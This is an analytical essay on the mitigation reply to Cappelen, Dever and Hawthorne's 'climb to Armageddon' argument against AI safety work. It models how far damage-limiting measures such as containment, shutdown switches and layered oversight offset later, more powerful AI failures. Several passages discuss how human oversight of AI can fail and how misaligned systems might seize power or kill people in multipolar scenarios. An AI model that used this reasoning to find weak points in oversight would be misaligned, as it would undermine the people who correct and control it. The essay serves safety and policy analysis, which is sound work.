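# The mitigation reply to Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's "climb to Armageddon" argument

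## The argument against AI safety work and the mitigation reply

The "climb to Armageddon" is an argument against some artificial intelligence (AI) safety work. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne assume that AI systems will keep growing more powerful and that one will eventually fail badly. If so, they argue, a safety measure that only postpones the failure makes it worse, because the system that fails will be more powerful. One of the three answers they consider, the mitigation reply, is to accept that the failure will come and try to limit the damage.

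Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne posted *AI safety* on the preprint server arXiv in 2024, and *Philosophical Studies* published it with the same abstract in July 2025 (volume 182, pages 1933–1950). They present the argument as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks absurd, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. But they also call the argument "remarkably robust", and they mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as policies that might follow from it.

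### The doomed climber

A rock climber sets out on a climb that an onlooker is certain she cannot finish. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk is a safety device, but here it will only let her climb higher before she falls. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, while a fall from further up could kill her. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that handing her the chalk would be irresponsible.

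In this simple form the onlooker is sure of everything: that she will fall, that a higher fall is worse, and that chalk means a higher fall. The authors then relax most of this. Suppose spikes and pillows lie scattered on the ground, so that a high fall sometimes ends softly. Or suppose a more powerful AI also helps people to build better safety devices. A higher fall may still be worse in expectation, that is, on average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The "non-deterministic" version of the argument needs only that. Applied to AI, its four premises are:

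1. Certain Failure: a safety failure will occur.
2. Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. Common Decency: you shouldn't do a thing when you expect doing it to turn out worse than leaving it undone.

An AI system's power at failure is its capability when it first fails, which corresponds to the climber's height. Safety measures raise the expected power at failure (Comparison), and whatever raises it also makes the expected outcome worse (Getting Worse). We should therefore expect a worse world with safety measures than without them, so we should not adopt them (Common Decency). Certain Failure rules out the ordinary case for safety work, which is that it could lower the probability of failure. If failure is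 certain, safety measures can change only when it happens and how bad it is.

Getting Worse also has a "careful version", which the authors put in a footnote and on which much of the debate about mitigation turns. It holds that if we rank the available actions by the expected height of the fall, we get the same order as if we rank them by expected badness. With *h* for height (or power at failure) and *b* for badness, this means that for any two actions A and B:

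E[*h* | A] > E[*h* | B] exactly when E[*b* | A] > E[*b* | B]

This claim about actions is false if even one available action changes the damage without changing the height.

Cappelen and colleagues support the premise by contrasting climbers with AI. Past a certain height, any fall kills the climber, so climbing further adds nothing to the harm. They see no clear ceiling on the harm AI could do, since a system able to kill everyone might also be able to enslave and torture them. If there is a ceiling, they say, the argument applies until the system reaches it.

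Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne suggest defining an AI failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and a climbing failure as a fall to the ground that kills the climber. The climbing definition fits poorly with their own story, in which a fall from four feet only breaks bones and so would not count as a failure. They call the choice of definition "delicate" and think that others would work. But under the 10,000-death threshold, even the early AI failure that we should prefer, according to their argument, is a catastrophe.

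The argument does not cover every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments does not make them more dangerous over time, and locking a door does not produce more powerful burglars. Aircraft are a closer case, because Cappelen and colleagues allow that maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aeroplanes and so to deadlier crashes. But they think the benefits of mass air travel plainly outweigh this. They leave nuclear safety open, because one accident might set off others.

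An early commenter on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk, replied to a post of the abstract that the argument missed its target, because the main safety measure people are arguing for is to pause or halt AI development. This objection fairly limits the argument's reach but does not refute it. A pause keeps the climber where she is, so Comparison is false of it unless it somehow leads to a more powerful system at the first failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne themselves list bans among the argument's possible consequences. Another commenter, in a mirror of the same thread, asked whether the argument simply assumes its conclusion. That complaint fits Certain Failure best, and a defender of mitigation can set it aside, having already granted that premise.

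### Optimism and holism

Optimists reject Certain Failure. Cappelen and colleagues dismiss the everyday optimist, who expects safety work to make disasters rarer, because rarer disasters mean a longer wait for the next one and a more powerful system when it arrives. They take seriously the optimist who believes that safety can improve faster than danger grows, perhaps with help from AI itself. If the possible harm has no upper limit, safety would then have to come arbitrarily close to perfection. They give three reasons to doubt that it can: safety measures depend on fallible people, rules and devices ("bottlenecking"); each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, while doing damage takes no precision (the "perfection barrier"); and even if safety keeps pace on average, danger will sometimes be ahead ("equilibrium fluctuation").

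Cappelen and Hawthorne return to these obstacles in a later paper with Goldstein, *AI Survival Stories*, where they work with probabilities instead of certainty. The paper describes four ways in which humanity might survive, each a separate layer of protection. If each layer has an even chance of holding when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. This result is compatible with Certain Failure, since a person can doubt that AI will destroy humanity and still be sure that it will one day kill 10,000 people.

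Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse, but they think it is a mistake to consider only that failure. Some hope that a serious accident will teach people more than a mild one, as a broken ankle might make the climber rethink her methods. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. Other holists expect the benefits of AI to outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a gamble, since a system that could cure cancer could also create a horrific virus.

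A third group of holists believes that the final catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does, and wants to save lives along the way. The authors illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it raises the death toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000, but is obviously right because it lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000. The authors reply that nobody can be so sure about AI, and that an early disaster might change the later ones. The loss of the village, for example, could prompt the town to protect itself. They concede that the net effect of safety measures in such a case is complicated.

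Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne misclassify the holist reply, at least in the form the village example gives it, when they say that holists challenge Comparison. Comparison is true in that example, because the first attack is bigger if someone saves the village. The example instead undermines the careful version of Getting Worse, on which ranking outcomes by the size of the first attack matches ranking them by how badly things go overall. The authors come close to saying this when they explain the example. Mitigation attacks the same premise, but it does so by reducing the harm of the first failure itself, whereas the village case counts harm outside that failure. A defender of safety work can use both replies.

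### Mitigation, with numbers

The mitigator accepts Certain Failure and rejects Getting Worse. In AI, mitigation means anything that limits the scope and severity of a failure once it happens, just as a net or cushions at the foot of the cliff would limit the harm from the climber's fall. Cappelen and colleagues give two examples from the technical literature. Safe interruptibility is research on AI systems that people can switch off safely, and containment keeps a system cut off from the outside world. Prevention covers measures that avert or postpone a failure, like the climber's chalk.

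The authors give no numbers, but a simple model shows what mitigation would have to achieve. Suppose the harm an AI system would do by failing doubles every year, so that a failure in year *t* does 2^*t* units of harm. Without prevention, the system fails in year 4 and does 16 units of harm. With prevention, it fails in year 6 and does 64. Prevention delays the failure by two years and quadruples the harm, as the argument predicts.

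If a net removes a share *r* of the harm, the later failure does 64 × (1 − *r*) units of harm. This is less than the 16 units done by the earlier failure without a net when *r* is above 75%. Each further year of delay halves the share of the harm that the net can let through while still keeping the later failure less harmful than the earlier one.

That comparison flatters prevention, however, because it gives the net only to the climber who has the chalk. Someone could put up the net and withhold the chalk. With a net that removes 80% of the harm at any height, there are four possible outcomes:

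| | Year of failure | Harm without the net | Harm with the net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prevention | 4 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Prevention | 6 | 64 | 12.8 |

The mitigator is right that Getting Worse fails across these four options. Prevention with a net leads to a more powerful system at failure than doing nothing does, but to less harm (12.8 against 16). The premise still holds within each column, because prevention makes the harm four times as large with or without the net. The best option is the net alone.

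### Two questions about the net

It helps to separate two questions that Cappelen and colleagues do not clearly distinguish. One is whether mitigation is worth doing in itself. The other is whether it would allow someone who accepts the argument to resume work on prevention.

The argument has no force against a pure net, which reduces the harm from a fall without changing its height. The premise Comparison covers only measures that raise the expected power at failure, and without it the other premises yield no conclusion about such a net. In the model, the net cuts the harm from 16 to 3.2, and even one that removed only a tenth of the harm would be worth having if it required few resources. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept something close to this. They write that if we knew an AI system was going to infect someone with a dangerous virus tomorrow, their argument would be no reason against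 developing antivirals, and that they have "no quarrel with ordinary mitigation efforts" unless these speed up the development of more powerful AI. Their case against mitigation as a whole therefore needs the further claim that few nets are pure in practice. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, are not pure nets, because they make a fall less likely as well as less severe.

Defining failure by a threshold of 10,000 deaths causes a problem here. Suppose an AI system does something that would have killed 50,000 people, but good emergency planning holds the toll to 9,000. By the definition, no failure has occurred. The first failure will then come later, from a more powerful system, so the emergency planning satisfies Comparison after all, only because it worked so well. The sensible fix is to classify the event by the harm it would have done without the planning. Otherwise the most effective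 mitigation counts as prevention, and the argument applies to it too.

Making prevention the better choice is much harder. Mitigation that removes the same share of the harm at every level of power cannot do it, however large the share, because the later failure remains worse by the same ratio. Mitigation has to work much better on the later failure than on the earlier one. If it removes 80% of the harm in year 4, it has to remove more than 95% in year 6 for the delay to reduce the harm. If mitigation held the harm to a fixed amount, whatever the system's power, the two failures would be equally bad, and the benefits of two more years of working AI could then make prevention the better choice.

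The defender of safety work has the strongest case when the net is not ready in year 4 and prevention gives time to finish it. Failure then causes 16 units of harm in year 4 or 12.8 in year 6, so the chalk is worth giving. This result depends on how effective the net is after the two extra years. If it removes only 70% of the harm of a year-6 failure, rather than 80%, the harm is 19.2 units, and it would have been better for the climber to fall in year 4.

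## How much harm mitigation can remove when people and devices are fallible

The benefit of a net depends on how much of the harm it removes, and the 70% and 80% in the model were only illustrations. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that any real net could stay good enough as AI becomes more powerful. They cite bottlenecking, the perfection barrier and equilibrium fluctuation, the same reasons they give against optimism.

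Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne direct these reasons at people who worry about a "final AI Armageddon", not at ordinary mitigation such as the antivirals. The antivirals are an easy case because we would know the weapon and the date, and most AI failures will not come with that much notice. After setting out all three barriers, they add that they "haven't argued that Mitigation will make the situation worse". If the barriers hold, it follows at most that mitigation achieves too little. Showing that it does damage requires a separate argument about the timing of failure.

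### A ceiling on reliability

Bottlenecking works against mitigation because measures that limit harm often depend on human oversight, regulation and physical fail-safes (such as devices that cut the power), all of which sometimes fail. Cappelen and colleagues think that no amount of effort can raise the reliability of these safeguards above some ceiling. The harm that AI could do keeps growing exponentially, so mitigation falls behind.

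The authors do not say how high the ceiling is, but a formula shows how much depends on it. Let *D* be the harm a failure would do without mitigation, and *r* the probability that mitigation works. Suppose for simplicity that it removes all of the harm when it works and none when it doesn't. Then:

Expected harm = (1 − *r*) × *D*

With a ceiling of 99%, expected harm starts at a hundredth of *D*. It reaches the original *D* after about 6.6 doublings, since 2^6.6 is roughly 100, and then rises above it. If potential harm doubles every year, as in the earlier example, that takes less than seven years. With a ceiling of 99.9%, it takes about ten doublings, so making mitigation ten times less likely to fail gains only 3.3 more. To hold expected harm steady, engineers and regulators would have to halve the failure rate with every doubling, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%. According to Bottlenecking,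 they can't do this for ever, and that seems right.

But this compares a future failure with mitigation to a failure today without it. Someone deciding whether to put up a net needs to compare the same fall with and without it. After seven doublings, one unit of potential harm has become 128. The 99% net reduces this to 1.28 units in expectation, which is more than the original unit but far less than 128. For any *r* above zero, mitigation is better than none at the same level of power, and it removes more harm as AI becomes more powerful.

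The outlook is better if harm has a maximum, which Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne leave open in their footnote on fatal heights. With a 99% net, expected harm could then never exceed 1% of that maximum, however powerful AI became. If the worst outcome is the death of all eight billion people, the limit is still 80 million expected deaths. For anyone worried about Armageddon, it also matters how the net fails. If it fails completely one time in a hundred, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies, whereas if it always lets through 1% of the harm, the expected deaths are the same but humanity survives.

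Reliability could fall as AI becomes more powerful, which is a more serious problem for the mitigator. People who can supervise a system today may not understand its successor. If *r* drops from 99% to 90% while *D* doubles, expected harm rises twentyfold. The formula still supports mitigation in that case, but the net gives much less protection than its past performance suggests.

### Ripples and fluctuations

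Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the perfection barrier with a dartboard. Hitting a bullseye that takes up a tenth of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target. They think the barrier is even higher for mitigation than for prevention, and compare mitigation to cancelling a ripple in a pond. Anyone can make a ripple by throwing in a rock, but cancelling it would take very precise interventions, which become more complex as the ripple grows. Likewise, an AI system can do widespread damage more or less at random, but the response has to be exact. AI might rebuild ruined infrastructure afterwards, but it could not revive people who had died.

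The pond is a good analogy for repair, but a lot of mitigation is set up before anything goes wrong. The climber's net is in place before she falls, and containment, one of the authors' own examples, is in place before the AI system misbehaves. A wall across the middle of the pond would keep half of the water still without anyone having to calculate the shape of the ripple. Builders can put a wall in the wrong place or make it too low, but death is irreversible, which is a reason to put more effort into nets and less into repairs. A net that only halves the number of deaths is still worth a great deal, whereas preventing a final catastrophe means succeeding every time.

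Equilibrium fluctuation, in which mitigation sometimes lapses, is a worry even if mitigation keeps pace with AI's power on average. A small lapse does more damage when the system is more powerful, and Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that, given enough time, one lapse will be large enough to cause a catastrophe.

A lapse in mitigation does harm only if a failure happens during it. Suppose mitigation lets through 1% of the harm from a failure in nine years out of ten, and 10% in the tenth. If a failure of a given size is equally likely in every year, the expected harm is the same as if mitigation let through 1.9% every year. The variation matters if failures tend to coincide with lapses, as they might. A new capability could both cause a failure and surprise the emergency services, or a hostile person could wait for the bad year. In such cases, the figure to plan for is 10%.

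### Layers of defence

Bottlenecking limits how reliable any one person, rule or device can be, but a combination of them can be more reliable. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) cite the climbing paper on bottlenecks and accept its point. They conclude that safety requires "defence in depth", or several protections that can each hold if the others fail. Nuclear safety, for example, relies on emergency plans as well as on reliable reactors. Dung and Mai calculate that ten independent techniques, each of which fails 10% of the time, would all fail together only once in ten billion. If the failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single technique.

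Failures of real safeguards are probably partly correlated. Suppose a monitoring team, a legal power to order a shutdown and a physical cut-off are each 90% reliable. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), a tenth of the failure rate of a single layer that is 99% reliable. But if a shared weakness, such as dependence on the same communications network, defeats all three 2% of the time, the joint failure rate rises to about 2.1% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001), which is worse than the single 99% layer. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, but halving how often that weakness causes failure would bring the rate down to 1.1%.

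There is still a limit to how much harm mitigation can remove, but it depends mainly on the weaknesses that the layers of safeguards share. This limit is less damaging to the mitigator's case than the original objection, because people can look for shared weaknesses and remove some of them. Because safeguards can share weaknesses, a long list of them is poor evidence of safety unless somebody has checked how they could fail together.

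Dung and Mai examined whether seven alignment techniques, which are methods of getting AI systems to behave as intended, might fail under the same conditions. They considered seven such conditions and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them, though with notable variation. One condition is a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which could defeat methods that had worked until then. Another is that developers may be unwilling to pay for safety. Either could plausibly weaken mitigation too. But Dung and Mai did not analyze monitoring and governance controls, which they consider promising as extra layers because they are so different from alignment techniques. That supports adding mitigation to prevention, although the argument is theoretical and does not establish how often both would fail together.

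### Small risks over thousands of years

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues restate the bottlenecking objection over a longer period. They discuss "oversight", the scenario in which people reliably detect and disable AI systems that aim to destroy humanity. A human overseer might miss the danger, or a shutdown switch might not work. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, and over that time even small risks of this kind add up. They also expect the risk to grow, because old safety techniques may not work on more powerful systems.

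The total chance of destruction depends heavily on how the yearly risk changes. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives a 63% chance of destruction over 1,000 years and 95% over 3,000. But a risk that starts at 1% and halves every year gives a total chance below 2%, however long the period. A slower decline may not be enough. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the total is only about 7% after 1,000 years, but it keeps rising towards 100%.

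Bottlenecking implies that the yearly risk cannot keep halving and must settle at some minimum. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give no figure for this minimum, though their conclusion depends on it. At 0.1% a year, humanity will probably not survive 1,000 years, while at 0.001% the risk over the same period is about 1%.

A risk that fluctuates from year to year can produce the same total as a constant one. The authors expect dangerous periods when AI gains a new capability that existing safety methods do not fully control. If one year in every fifty carried a 5% risk and the rest carried none, the chance of destruction over 1,000 years would be 64%.

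Small risks add up in this way only if they are at least partly independent, as the authors note. If a single fact, such as whether a shutdown switch works on advanced AI, determined the outcome for every year, humanity would face one risk instead of a thousand separate ones. Correlation between years therefore lowers the total risk, unlike correlation between layers of defence, which raises it.

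Mitigation lowers the yearly risk in this calculation. Suppose that once every ten years, on average, an AI failure occurs that would destroy humanity if nothing limited the damage. Without mitigation, humanity could expect to last about ten years. If mitigation works 99% of the time, the risk falls to 0.1% a year and humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years. The three independent layers would extend that to 10,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues may be right that none of this is permanent safety, but most people would still want the extra time.

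### AI systems that restrain one another

If human overseers are a bottleneck, perhaps other AI systems could do some of the overseeing. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, Dung (2025) considers "multipolar" futures in which there are many AI systems with superhuman abilities. If one of them tried to take control, others might stop it. Dung compares this with human society, where no one has destroyed humanity so far because nobody can do it alone and large groups with that aim struggle to coordinate. In his scenario, some or all of the AI systems could be misaligned with human goals.

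*AI Survival Stories* briefly mentions such a stalemate as an extreme case of oversight to which equilibrium fluctuation still applies. In their response to Dung, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept multipolar outcomes as a fifth survival story, but they describe it as one in which aligned AIs restrain misaligned ones. They first support this story with a simple model. If there is only one superintelligent system, humanity survives only if that system is aligned. If there are many, some will be aligned, and they could bargain for a share of the world's resources, which would be enough for humanity to survive. A cautious person would prefer, for example, a guaranteed half of the resources to an even chance of getting everything or nothing.

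But Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne note that the systems might fight instead of bargaining, or that the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned ones around. Aligned systems might also have less bargaining power, because alignment can make a system less capable. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to say whether one superintelligent system or many would be safer.

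Dung's own version needs no aligned systems, so the worry about less capable aligned systems does not affect it. But it has another weakness as mitigation, because a misaligned system has a reason to stop a rival from seizing power but no obvious reason to stop it from killing 10,000 people. A stalemate might save humanity from extinction and still allow many failures in the climbing argument's sense. Systems that different companies build in similar ways might also share the same flaws, and so would not be independent safeguards.

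No one appears to have published a reply to the mitigation passage itself. Dung's commentary and the three others that Cappelen and colleagues answer are about *AI Survival Stories*, and the LessWrong comments on the climbing argument do not discuss mitigation.

### Societal resilience and hurried repairs

Some researchers argue more broadly for limiting the damage from AI, under the name of societal resilience. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observes that many existing approaches try to change how companies develop and release AI, and proposes a three-step cycle through which society could also adapt to AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad set of defences, with alignment as only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and say it must become central.

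Resilience could avoid some of the shared weaknesses. Hospitals, water companies and banks have their own staff and procedures, so their defences may be more independent of one another than three safeguards inside a single AI company. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI capabilities. If they are right, potential harm may grow more slowly than capabilities do. When potential harm doubles every year, mitigation that removes 99% of it keeps expected harm below its starting level for less than seven years. If potential harm doubled every three years, that period would be about twenty years. But some kinds of harm, such as those from an engineered virus, do not depend on organisations changing. And organisations that are slow to adopt AI may be just as slow to build defences against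 it.

People can also make mistakes when they hurry. A string of technology outages in November 2026 affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and several US government agencies. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani 2026) reports that organisations are racing to patch software flaws that AI tools have uncovered, which can cause new glitches. AI had recently helped to find flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and the security work that followed caused some limited outages and delays. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA) to this patching. The NSA said only that the network went offline during scheduled routine maintenance. The government and most of the companies said there was no evidence that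 the outages were related or came from a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI did not cause its own.

The PHP episode is weak evidence about catastrophes. A few hours offline is a minor harm compared with 10,000 deaths, and the patches may well have prevented something worse. Patching is also partly prevention, because closing a hole can stop an attack. Still, the episode shows how bottlenecks and shared weaknesses can combine when many hurried people have to fix the same widely used software. The perfection barrier would also lead us to expect AI to be worse at patching bugs than at exploiting them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not quite as good at patching.

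The outages also show that the formula omits the harm mitigation itself can do. If the measures do an amount of harm *c*, the expected total is (1 − *r*) × *D* + *c*, and mitigation is worth having only if *r* × *D* is greater than *c*. A rushed patch for a trivial flaw could fail this test. But a measure that works only one time in ten against a failure that would kill 10,000 people still saves 1,000 lives on average. It would have to do a lot of damage of its own to be a bad idea, provided it does not also change when the failure happens.

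## Whether mitigation delays failure or makes its timing less certain

A measure that limits damage could still make things worse overall if it also changed when the failure happens. Cappelen and colleagues expect mitigation to affect timing, because they find it implausible that mitigation could be "completely independent from prevention". Mitigation may postpone the failure until AI is more powerful. Or it may leave the average date unchanged but make very early and very late failures more likely, in which case the extra damage from the late ones outweighs the damage avoided in the early ones.

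### How prevention and mitigation overlap

Cappelen and colleagues do not argue at length for the overlap between limiting damage and preventing failure, but examples are easy to find. One is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately misleading inputs. Cappelen and colleagues think this both limits the damage from malicious attacks and removes weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Another is containment. If an AI system has no access to the internet, its mistakes will do less harm, and some that would have killed thousands of people will do no harm at all, so the first failure will come later.

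People who study other catastrophes have the same trouble drawing the line. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The paper says that the boundaries "aren't crisp" and that one activity may help at several stages. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly says that, for AI, the same institutions and infrastructure may support both control and recovery, and that preparations for recovery begin before anything has failed.

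The overlap may still be small. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also think that an activity often helps mainly at one stage, and a stock of antivirals seems unlikely to postpone an AI failure by much. Cappelen and colleagues say that mitigation may sometimes speed up disasters, but they then discuss only the cases where it slows them down. By their own reasoning, an earlier failure is milder, so speeding it up would count in mitigation's favor. If harm doubles every year, a measure that brought the failure forward by a year would halve the harm, even if it did nothing else to reduce it.

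### The cost of delay

To show that delay is harmful, Cappelen and colleagues compare a scenario with mitigation to one without it. With mitigation, the failure comes later and does more damage. They define expected damage as the damage at failure multiplied by the probability of failure, and conclude that mitigation increases it if damage rises in proportion to the delay.

But this calculation leaves out the harm that mitigation removes. Certain Failure makes the probability of failure 1 in both scenarios, so the comparison depends only on the damage. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne count that damage as if the net only postponed the fall. That would be the right way to assess chalk, but applying it to a net assumes that the net doesn't make the fall less harmful, which the mitigator denies.

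Cappelen and colleagues do not work out how much harm a measure would have to remove to make up for a delay, but the doubling example gives an answer. Suppose mitigation postpones the failure from year *t* to year *t* + *d* and removes a share *r* of the harm. It leaves people better off than doing nothing when:

2^(*t* + *d*) × (1 − *r*) < 2^*t*, which simplifies to *r* > 1 − 2^(−*d*)

The result depends on the length of the delay, not on the starting year. A one-year delay is worth accepting if mitigation removes more than 50% of the harm. The threshold is 75% for a two-year delay, 90% for a delay of about 3.3 years, and only 6% for a one-month delay. By the same formula, a net that removes 80% of the harm can postpone the failure by up to 2.3 years before it does more harm than good.

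These thresholds are much lower if harm grows more slowly. If harm doubled every three years, mitigation would have to remove 21% of it to offset a one-year delay, instead of 50%. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne seem to assume even slower growth, since they describe damage as rising in proportion to time. On that assumption, a delay from year 4 to year 6 increases the harm by half, and mitigation would have to remove a third of it, compared with three quarters when harm doubles yearly.

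The formula also treats each year of delay as a year of growth in AI's power, which is true only if AI keeps improving at the same pace during the delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), an economic model of proposals to slow AI development, distinguishes two kinds of danger. "State hazard" builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in use. "Step hazard" comes with each gain in capability, however fast developers make it.

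Gan does not discuss the climbing argument, but the distinction between step hazard and state hazard matters for it. If all the danger were step hazard, slower development would postpone the failure without changing the system's power when it failed. If it were all state hazard, slower development would reduce that power, because AI would spend longer at each level and so would probably fail at a lower one. A limit on computer chips might therefore delay the failure for years without increasing the system's power when it fails. But for a shutdown switch that averts accidents while development continues, the formula should include the full delay.

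The thresholds are a little too strict on mitigation because they include only the harm that the failure does. They leave out the value of two extra years of life for the people it would have killed.

### The cost of uncertain timing

Cappelen and colleagues argue that even if mitigation doesn't change the average date of failure, it could "spread out the probability distribution of failure times". Because damage rises faster the later failure comes, people lose more when it comes later than average than they gain when it comes earlier.

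This claim also comes without numbers, but the doubling example supports it. A failure that is certain to happen in year 4 does 16 units of harm. If failure is equally likely in year 2 or year 6, the average date is the same, but the harm is either 4 or 64 units, which averages 34. Mitigation that spread the dates in this way would have to remove about 53% of the harm to break even (1 − 16/34).

More generally, if the failure is equally likely to come *s* years early or *s* years late, the expected harm rises by a factor of (2^*s* + 2^(−*s*))/2. Spreading the dates is always cheaper than delaying the failure by the same number of years, and much cheaper when that number is small:

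| Years | Harm to remove if the failure comes that much later | Harm to remove if it is equally likely to come that much earlier or later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 75% | 53% |
| 3 | 88% | 75% |

The last column also applies when people don't know whether a measure will hasten the failure or postpone it. A measure that is equally likely to hasten it by a year or postpone it by a year raises expected harm by 25%, even though the expected date of failure stays the same.

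These figures assume that mitigation works equally well early and late. The late failure accounts for 32 of the 34 units of expected harm, so the net's effect on that failure matters most. If the net removed 80% of the harm in year 2 but only half in year 6, the expected harm would be 16.4 units, slightly worse than with no mitigation. A net that did nothing in year 2 would still break even if it removed 56% of the harm in year 6.

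The spread argument works only if each year adds more harm than the one before. Mathematicians call such a damage curve convex, and the general result is Jensen's inequality. If harm rose by a steady four units a year, failure in year 2 would do 8 units and failure in year 6 would do 24. The average would be 16, the same as for a certain failure in year 4, so the spread would not increase the expected harm.

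If harm has a maximum, spreading the dates can even reduce the expected harm. Suppose damage stops rising at 16 units. The early failure then does 4 units and the late one 16, for an average of 10. The spread helps here because an early failure does much less damage and a late one can do no more. Spreading the dates in this example increases the expected harm only if a failure in year 6 would do more than 28 units. It is uncertain whether AI's harm has a ceiling, but anyone who thinks a failure in the near future could already kill nearly everyone has little reason to worry about spread.

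The authors also don't explain why mitigation would widen the range of dates instead of narrowing it. An untested shutdown switch might widen it, because the switch could avert failures for years if it works but cause an early one if it goes wrong, perhaps by cutting off a system that hospitals depend on. But a measure that turned an even chance of failure in year 2 or year 6 into a certain failure in year 4 would cut expected harm from 34 units to 16, without reducing the harm that a failure in any given year would do.

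The spread argument also conflicts with the careful version of Getting Worse, which requires the rankings by power and by badness to match. Suppose power rises steadily with time while the harm from failure doubles each year. A certain failure in year 4 and an even chance of failure in year 2 or year 6 then have the same expected power but very different expected harm, so the careful version is false. Cappelen and colleagues can avoid this by measuring power so that it doubles along with harm. But then the spread raises the expected power at failure, and the spread argument becomes another case of the first timing argument.

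### The coin-flip game

Cappelen and colleagues use a game to illustrate the effect of spread in timing. The player flips a fair coin, winning $100 on heads but losing the square of the number of flips, in dollars, on tails. They say spreading out the time to tails "by adding more flips" is a losing strategy, even if the average time stays the same.

Adding flips also raises the average, however. A loss of $100 after ten flips is larger than a loss of $1 after one, but that is an effect of delay. If the player flips a fair coin until tails comes up, the average is two flips. Making long runs likelier would require biasing the coin towards heads, which raises the average too. With a one-in-four chance of tails, for example, the average is four flips.

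A better game would hold the average timing of tails fixed. If tails always came on the tenth flip, the player would lose $100. If it were equally likely to come on the fifth or the fifteenth, the player would lose $25 or $225, or $125 on average. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's point still holds, but the spread adds 25% to the average loss, which a modest amount of mitigation could offset.

The winnings matter too. If the player collects $100 for every head before the first tails, the original game with a fair coin brings in $100 on average and costs only $6, so most people would be happy to play. AI is not like that if the loss is human extinction, and a game whose prize for continuing is so much larger than its penalty is a poor illustration of why late failures are so bad.

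### The climber's handles

Cappelen and colleagues end their discussion of mitigation with the example of easy-to-grab handles fixed to the mountain. The handles make the climb easier, so the climber gets higher before she falls, but she can also grab them to slow her fall. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ranking the options by height may not match ranking them by harm, and that climbing with handles "could be a great idea".

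This concession is larger than it looks. Just before it, the authors say that effective mitigation must neither increase the average time to failure nor spread out the possible dates. Handles do increase the average time to failure, yet they may still be worth having. An effect on timing is therefore not enough to rule a measure out. It is a drawback that the measure can outweigh if it softens the fall enough.

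By the break-even formula, if the handles let the climber go so high that an unbroken fall would do four times as much harm, they have to absorb more than 75% of that harm to leave the climber better off in a fall. Even then, an equally good net at the original height would be better, so handles are the best choice only when nobody can soften the fall without also helping the climber go higher, or when the extra height is valuable in itself. Containment may often fit the first case, since the same barrier that limits the harm from an accident also prevents some accidents.

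### Estimates for a real measure

Anyone applying these tests to a real measure would have to estimate how much the measure would reduce the harm from the failure that occurs with it in place. That failure may involve a much more powerful system than any engineers can test today. They would also have to estimate how far the measure shifts AI's power at failure, how much it widens or narrows the range of dates, and how steeply harm rises over that range. Each estimate needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that support for one step in a chain of events does not automatically extend to the whole chain, and a barrier with a good record of preventing small accidents might do little to contain a large one.

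Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's main scenario, halving that chance takes 2.9 months if a company devotes all its computing power to safety research, but this figure is based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The amount of harm that mitigation would remove is at least as uncertain, because there are no past AI failures with 10,000 deaths to learn from.

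Rough limits may be enough, though. Gan asks what a regulator could guarantee by knowing only the lowest plausible productivity of safety research, and the same approach works for mitigation. Suppose that extra hospital capacity would remove at least 20% of the harm from an AI failure and postpone it by a month at most. It would need to remove only 6% to justify that delay, so it would be worth having. Containment is harder to judge. If it might remove anywhere from 60% to 95% of the harm and postpone the failure by up to three years, it could fall well short of the 88% needed to justify a three-year delay. Only better estimates could then settle whether it is worth having.

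## Whether softer accidents lead people to build more dangerous AI

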